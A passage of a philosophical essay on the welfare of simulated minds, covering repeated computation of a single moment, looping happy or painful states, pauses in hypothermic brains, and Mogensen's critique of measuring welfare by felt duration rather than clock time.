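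Suppose instead that all 100 copies contain a person in endless agony. Keeping one copy guarantees that the agony continues, while the gamble has a 99 percent chance of ending it everywhere. If extra copies don't matter, the gamble is clearly better. If every copy matters equally, the two choices are equally bad, because a 1 percent chance of 100 agonies is as bad as one certain agony. Many people would probably be less sure of their answer here than when everyone is happy, which is some reason not to rely too heavily on Dai's original intuition.

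Tomasik, in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, starts from the principle that if you couldn't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you were, both deserve equal moral weight. This seems to support giving every copy full weight. Someone stuck in one repeated moment can't tell the seventh pass from the eighth, so it would be wrong to value the seventh and ignore the eighth. But Tomasik recognises that the principle depends on how many of "you" there are. If the passes share one experience, there is only one thing to weigh. The principle also doesn't fix the total, because someone could divide the value of one moment equally among all the passes, though starting another copy on a distant planet would then make your own pain matter less.

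### Whether a utilitarian would loop one happy moment forever

If repeats add value, someone who wants as much happiness as possible may have a reason to find one wonderful moment and recompute it forever. They have this reason only if they believe that simulated people feel pleasure, that a single step is long enough to contain some, that every repeat adds to the total, and that only the total matters.

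Even with all four beliefs, the operator gains nothing by looping an average moment, because the loop and the ordinary run in the example both produce 50 units in 10,000 passes. Looping is better only if the chosen moment is happier than the life it replaces. Suppose the operator finds a moment of joy worth 20 units a second. If passes count, ten seconds of recomputing it are worth 200 units. Since the loop is worth almost nothing on the other views, the operator should prefer it to the ordinary run only if they think there is more than about a 25 percent chance that passes count. Someone with the 10 percent credence should let the ordinary run continue.

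Utilitarians who reject one of the first three beliefs still face the worry. If one step is too short to feel, the operator can loop a minute instead, such as the one when someone's partner agrees to marry them. If only distinct moments count, the operator can change a detail each time. If only simulated time counts, the operator can run a mind that is always blissful and hardly ever does anything. Many people dislike the loop because it replaces a life with a supply of pleasure, and all these alternatives do that too.

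Conscious pleasure may need something close to a whole human life, with plans, memories and changing beliefs. If so, a utilitarian who maximised pleasure would have to create such lives. But that wouldn't fully answer the objection. Someone who thinks the loop would be a poor use of a universe even if it were full of pleasure already believes that something besides pleasure matters, whatever we later learn about consciousness.

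One possible reply is to value processes instead of states. If a process has to carry the person from one state to the next, this rules out recomputing a single step, but not looping the minute described in the proposal, because the person goes through thousands of states in that minute.

Utilitarians could instead value pleasure only when it forms part of a life. This rules out both the single step and the isolated minute, but they would have to explain why the surrounding life matters. If they say that friendships and achievements are good in themselves, they have given up hedonism. If they require a life with plans and beliefs, they may have to say that the pleasures of simpler animals don't count. This view also doesn't exclude every loop, because an operator could run one whole happy life repeatedly.

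Valuing variety excludes them, at least within one person's life. But Bramble's principle concerns how well a life goes for the person living it, so it doesn't stop an operator from creating 10,000 people and giving each of them the same wonderful moment once, since it would be new to each person. To prevent this, utilitarians would have to discount a pleasure because someone else has already had it. They would then need the record of past experiences that the critic of utilitarianism complained about, and they would face Bostrom's objection that a pain in a distant galaxy can't make yours matter less.

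Appealing to variety or to lives also has awkward implications for pain. If a looped joy is worthless because it is repetitive or belongs to no real life, a looped agony should be harmless for the same reason. Anyone who thinks the joy is worthless but the agony is terrible has to treat pleasure and pain differently. Some philosophers do think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, but that doesn't follow from looping a happy moment being pointless.

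## Clock speed and pauses: comparing simulated and biological welfare

An operator can pause a simulated toothache or restart it from a saved copy, which no dentist can do with a real one. The operator can also run it a thousand times slower or faster than usual. These powers make simulated pain look very unlike ours, but they have partial parallels in biology. Surgeons can stop and restart a living brain, within limits, and some animals have much faster senses than we do.

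### Brains that stop and start again

Surgeons sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation to repair the large artery that leaves the heart. They cool the patient first, often to about 18 degrees Celsius, because a cold brain uses less energy and can go longer without fresh blood. As the patient cools, electrodes on the scalp show the brain's electrical activity breaking up into bursts. The silences between the bursts grow longer until the trace goes flat. When the surgeons warm the patient, the same stages occur in reverse.

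McDevitt, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest*, reviewed 40 studies covering 3,287 patients. Depending on the study, 0 to 21 percent of patients had neurological problems after surgery, ranging from confusion to paralysis. Most patients had none, which suggests that memory and character can survive without continuous electrical activity.

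Cooling a brain until its electrical trace goes flat is the closest biological equivalent to pausing a simulation, but the comparison is loose. Cooling slows the brain's chemistry without halting it, and doctors often call a trace flat if the scalp electrodes pick up less than two millionths of a volt for two or three minutes. A paused simulation can resume with every number unchanged even after a century, but a brain can't be kept cold that long. Only six of the studies followed patients' long-term development, all in children, and most of the six linked longer electrical silence to poorer results.

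It is hard to test whether patients feel anything during the silence, because they are already under anaesthetic. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) tried with 36 patients, playing the words "apple", "pear" and "banana" through headphones after the circulation had stopped. None of the 35 people they later interviewed remembered the words. When asked to name three fruits, three patients named the right ones, which might be a sign of unconscious learning, but these fruits are so common that it could easily have been luck.

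The team got usable brain recordings from only nine patients. Three showed slow waves, of a kind also seen in sleep, while the circulation was stopped. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. Oddly, all three recordings had been flat just beforehand, when blood was still reaching the brain.

One patient did remember an experience like *Groundhog Day*, in which the same person kept saying the same things and seemed likely to go on forever. The patient apparently placed this outside the intensive care room, so it may not date from the operation. Still, the patient could complain about the repetition only because each repeat had left a trace in memory, whereas the stuck simulator's passes leave none.

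Changing a brain's speed is harder than stopping it. A simulation slows down evenly because all its cells update at the same swap, whereas activity in a cooling brain breaks up into bursts. No drug can give someone a day's worth of thought in a minute.

We can't return a biological brain to an exact earlier state and run it again, as we can with a simulation. To restore someone's brain to its condition at noon, we would need a record of every cell's voltage, every synapse's strength and the surrounding chemistry, and a way to recreate all of this in tissue that had since changed, and we have neither. A sedative can prevent a patient from remembering an operation, but the brain keeps changing during it without forming a lasting memory. The uncopyable quantum events that Aaronson proposes may also make an exact rerun impossible in principle. If he is wrong, brains differ from simulations in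 this respect only because we lack the technology to restore them.

### Measuring welfare by how long it feels

A simulation's speed matters a great deal to how much pleasure or pain it contains in an hour. One way to measure this is by felt duration, which is how long an experience feels to the person having it. By this measure, a simulated person who lives through a week while an hour passes in the computer room has a week's worth of pleasure and pain.

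Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than we do. If such a mind fits thousands of years of life into one calendar year, they think its gain in well-being should be measured by those thousands of years. At a thousand times our speed, an hour would count as nearly six weeks.

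They think digital minds could get much more out of the same resources than humans can, for reasons that include speed, cheap copying and freedom from boredom. Doubling a mind's speed would take roughly twice the hardware, at least until the speed became very high, so the operator could run a second mind at the original speed for the same money. But speeding up the first mind gives more life to somebody who already exists, which matters to people who care about making existing people better off but see no reason to create new ones.

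Shulman and Bostrom give little argument for measuring welfare this way, since their paper is mainly about what follows if digital minds have such strong claims on resources. The idea is attractive, though. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it seems natural to measure its length by how long it feels.

### Mogensen's two accounts of felt duration

Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, 2025) that the idea becomes less attractive once we ask what felt duration is. It must be something in the experience itself, rather than a belief about how long the experience lasted. Someone who has six minutes of pain and believes it lasted five has still had six minutes of pain. Psychologists have also found that, for short intervals, people's sense of time dragging or flying is unrelated to their estimates of how much time has passed. Mogensen considers two accounts of what this feature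 of experience might be.

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips propose that how long something feels depends on how fast we are thinking. On their account, we notice how fast events happen compared with what is going on in our minds, so the world seems to slow down when our thoughts race. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. People in such emergencies often say their thoughts sped up.

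Mogensen finds this plausible as an account of why time seems to slow down, but he can't see why it should make a pain worse. Suppose two people have equally intense pain for ten seconds, and one of them thinks faster during it. The speed itself seems irrelevant, though extra thoughts about how terrible the pain is may well intensify it. He also doubts that we could compare amounts of thought between very different minds, any more than we can compare the charge flowing through a wire with the water flowing through a pipe.

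The other account, which the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends, divides experience into frames, like those of a film. Each frame feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer when the experience of it contains more frames. This would fit the differences between animals in how fast a light must flicker to look steady. A flickering light looks steady to us at about 60 flashes a second, but the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can still see the flicker at 140. If more frames mean more felt time, the flycatcher may have more experience per second than we do.

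Mogensen denies that we should measure pain by counting its frames, because a mind's experience might be continuous, with no frames at all. We would then have to say that a minute of its pain contained no definite number of experiences, infinitely many, or exactly one, and none of these answers is useful for measuring pain. For example, if any unbroken stretch counts as one experience, eight hours of agony would be no worse for such a mind than one second. Anyone who thinks the number of frames matters therefore has to explain why.

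One possible explanation is that faster frames capture more variation. Suppose a pain alternates quickly between intensities of 8 and 2, and slow frames blur it into a steady 5. If badness rises faster than intensity, say as its square, the sharp version has an average badness of (64 + 4) ÷ 2 = 34, while the blurred version has only 25. If slow frames do average pains this way, which Mogensen calls pure conjecture, this might justify extra concern for some fast minds. But it doesn't apply to a steady pain, which has no variation.

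Mogensen's other explanation assumes that pain comes in short bursts with unconscious gaps between them. If each burst lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y* milliseconds, pain fills only a fraction *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. Faster frames could pack the bursts more closely together, and the person would then spend more time in pain. But once the gaps have gone, there is no more time to fill, so the pain can become worse by a factor of at most

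(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*

Suppose each frame produces a 10-millisecond burst of pain, followed by a 30-millisecond gap. One second then contains 25 bursts, or a quarter of a second of pain. Doubling the frame rate without shortening the bursts gives 50 bursts and half a second of pain. At four times the original rate, the bursts fill the whole second. Running the mind even faster would shorten the bursts, adding frames but no more time in pain. A higher frame rate can therefore multiply the pain per second by at most 1 + 30/10 = 4.

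This is a strong reason to doubt that a fast digital mind could suffer a million times as much per hour as we do. For that to be true on this explanation, we would have to be conscious for only a millionth of our waking lives, or less than a tenth of a second in a sixteen-hour day. Even a fourfold increase would not show that felt duration matters in itself, since the pain would get worse by filling more clock time.

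Mogensen posted a summary of the paper online, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, and discussed the paper with readers. One reader asked what happens if the bursts take no time at all. Their total length would then be zero however many there were, yet a life full of such flashes of pain would surely be bad. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that he would have to think more about. Anyone who measures a simulation's pain by the clock faces the same problem, because pain that occurs only at the instant a pass finishes would always have a total duration of zero. For such a mind, counting the moments of pain seems better than measuring their duration, but a continuous mind would then need a different rule.

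In the same summary, Mogensen answers an argument from the researcher Jason Schukraft. Schukraft pointed out that an electric shock is bad because of how intense it feels, not because of its voltage, and asked why we should treat duration differently. Mogensen replies that voltage corresponds to how long your hand stays on the stove. The badness of the pain depends on how long the burning sensation lasts, he argues, and we can measure that by the clock. This seems right, but it leaves open whether a sensation in a simulation lasts as long as the computer takes to produce it.

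### Simone at different speeds

Many people believe in felt duration because of simulations, so Mogensen considers their best example. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers later use the recordings to simulate her life several times. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that each simulation is conscious. Every run performs the same computations and produces the same experiences, but one finishes in under an hour and another takes decades.

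It is natural to think that these lives contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain, because none of the simulated women could tell how fast her computer was running. If the amounts are equal despite such different clock times, clock time can't be the right measure, and felt duration looks like the obvious replacement.

Mogensen asks what it means to say that the lives are indistinguishable to the women living them, since we have to decide which moments to compare. If we compare them by the clock, the lives are easy to tell apart, because half an hour after the start one Simone is middle-aged and another is a newborn. If we compare them by the stage each woman has reached in her own life, they match perfectly, but then we have already assumed that her time counts rather than clock time.

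A defender could say that the lives are indistinguishable if their moments can be paired so that neither woman could tell the paired moments apart. Mogensen answers with the one-second and two-second pains of a mind with almost no memory. Pairing each moment *t* in the shorter pain with 2*t* in the longer one, so that half a second goes with one second, makes the pains match at every point. They are indistinguishable by this standard, yet the longer one seems worse.

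But this doesn't show that a slow simulation contains more pain than a fast one. A supporter of felt duration can agree that two seconds of simulated pain are worse than one if the computer calculates twice as many steps, but will deny it if the computer calculates the same steps at half the speed. Mogensen doesn't specify which case his example describes. In the 2023 version of his paper, he allows that felt duration could be a sum over the parts of an experience, so that even a mind with no memory of the first second could have twice as much felt duration.

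People who believe that the mind is a computation may appeal instead to Seth's point against them that an algorithm has an order but no speed. They can say that if the steps are the same, everything about the mind should be the same too. Mogensen answers that this treats a known weakness of computational models as a discovery about the mind. Thinking and feeling take time, so a model that leaves time out is incomplete. He is right that the model can't show that clock time is irrelevant. But the model's incompleteness doesn't show that clock time affects welfare, either. An account of the mind might need to include speed to explain why someone failed to catch a ball, and speed might still make no difference to how much a missed catch hurts.

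The argument doesn't depend on computers. We could imagine two living brains that go through the same physical changes at different speeds, each in surroundings that run at the same speed as the brain. Most people would probably still say that the two lives were equally good.

Most replies to the paper so far have come from online discussions. One of these, *draft amnesty week response to mogenson on subjective time*, considers which life you would choose if you knew everything about each in advance, including its length in clock time. People still tend to choose by subjective time. But according to the response, this doesn't explain why they do, and their choice is good evidence only if it is prudent.

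A reader of Mogensen's summary gave a more promising reply, pointing out that changing a processor's clock speed mostly changes how long the chip waits before sending the next signals. It hardly affects how fast signals travel through the chip. Suppose signals take a fifth of a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) to cross the chip. At four billion cycles a second, each cycle lasts a quarter of a nanosecond, so the chip is busy most of the time. At one billion cycles a second, it is busy for a fifth of a nanosecond and then idle for four-fifths of a nanosecond. The reader thought this waiting matters no more than time spent unconscious.

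If that is right, all the Simones could have equal amounts of pain even if we measure pain by the clock, because the slower runs only add idle time. This keeps the intuition without relying on felt duration, but it works only when the computer is slowed by adding idle time. If a single processor did the work of a thousand, it would take a thousand times as long and be busy throughout. It would be very strange if that Simone suffered a thousand times as much as one whose computer was slow because it kept waiting.

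Mogensen doesn't claim to have proved that clock time is the right measure. In the 2023 version, he takes seriously the possibility that neither kind of duration matters in itself, and that longer pains are usually worse because of some deeper property that normally accompanies length. This seems the most attractive response to the Simone case, but nobody has said what the property is. If it is the amount of processing that produces the feeling, recomputing a painful step might make things worse after all.

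### Pauses and repeated steps

The table compares the two measures for ten seconds of simulated pain. It assumes that an ordinary run takes ten seconds and hurts throughout.

| What the operator does | Amount of pain by felt duration | Amount of pain by the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the ten seconds normally | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Runs them a thousand times faster | 10 seconds | A hundredth of a second |
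| Runs them a thousand times slower | 10 seconds | Up to 2 hours 47 minutes, less any idle time |
| Pauses for 48 hours halfway through | 10 seconds | 10 seconds, if nobody feels anything during the pause |
| Recomputes one step for 48 hours halfway through | 10 seconds, unless each pass adds a felt moment of its own | 10 seconds if recomputing is painless, just over 48 hours if it hurts |
| Runs them 100 times from the same saved state | 1,000 seconds, if each run is a separate experience | 1,000 seconds, on the same condition |

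A pause should be harmless whether we measure pain by felt duration or by the clock. Felt duration doesn't grow because simulated time stops, and clock time counts only while somebody is in pain. Similarly, if one of the cooled patients had a headache, nobody would count the forty minutes of electrical silence as part of it. Mogensen suggests that consciousness might hold its content until the next update, as a screen does, in which case pain could continue through a pause. But a screen needs power to keep showing a picture, and a paused simulation with idle processors has only a stored list of numbers.

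The stuck simulator is a harder case because its processors keep running. If they produce pain, then on Mogensen's view, which measures pain by clock time, the pain lasts as long as they run. But the view doesn't settle whether they produce any. A simulator stuck for a weekend could be in agony for 48 hours or feel no pain, and we still need a theory of consciousness to decide which.

The stuck person would say afterwards that only a moment had passed, but that doesn't settle the felt duration of the pain, which isn't supposed to depend on judgements. If felt duration is a sum over frames, and each pass produces a frame, the person might have an enormous amount of it without noticing. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee, whose work Mogensen discusses, thinks that only the briefest experiences have a felt duration. On his view, there would be no total to work out, either here or in an ordinary headache.

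So supporters of felt duration have to say whether they count frames or simulated time. Counting simulated time gives the more natural result, because the weekend then adds nothing. But they can't defend that choice by appealing to how things feel to the person, because the question is whether the person feels anything on each pass. Counting frames would also require frames as short as a single step, far shorter than the 450 milliseconds that Herzog's experiments suggest.

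If the stuck machine runs faster, measuring happiness by clock time and by number of passes gives different totals. In the earlier example, 10,000 passes took ten seconds and were worth 50 units of happiness on both measures. A computer twice as fast would make 20,000 passes in ten seconds, which would be worth 100 units by number of passes but still 50 by clock time. Measuring by simulated time would give the value of a single step on either machine.

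Rerunning a painful episode is more worrying than recomputing a single state. If an operator reloads ten seconds of agony and runs them again, neither the frozen-time objection nor the worry that one step is too short applies. Only someone who accepts Unification, the view that identical runs produce a single experience, or who thinks that repeated pain does no further harm can say that the hundredth run makes nothing worse.

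### From a frozen state to a running one

If the frozen-time objection is right, nobody feels anything while the machine recomputes one state. That wouldn't show that simulated minds can't have welfare at all, because the objection applies only when simulated time isn't advancing, and in an ordinary run it is. Similarly, a patient whose brain activity has stopped presumably feels nothing, but this is no reason to think the patient feels nothing after recovering.

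The stronger conclusion also requires that a running simulation is only a series of frozen states, and that a series of things without feeling can't have any. Like O'Shaughnessy's claim about states, this argument would prove too much. A brain stuck in one physical condition might feel nothing either, so the same argument would show that we don't feel anything.

Godfrey-Smith, Seth and supporters of integrated information theory would reply that a simulation's states don't produce one another in the right way. But that objection applies equally to all simulations, including those that never get stuck recomputing one state.

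Suppose a powerful being caused the same fault in your brain. During a toothache, it lets your brain run for a millisecond, puts every particle back where it was, and repeats this for a weekend. From your point of view, nothing unusual happens. Did you have two days of toothache, a moment of it, or no pain at all until the being let you go on? The question seems as hard as it was for the computer, although nobody doubts that you can have a toothache. The case is strange because the being can reset you, and it doesn't arise in real life only because nobody has that power over a brain.
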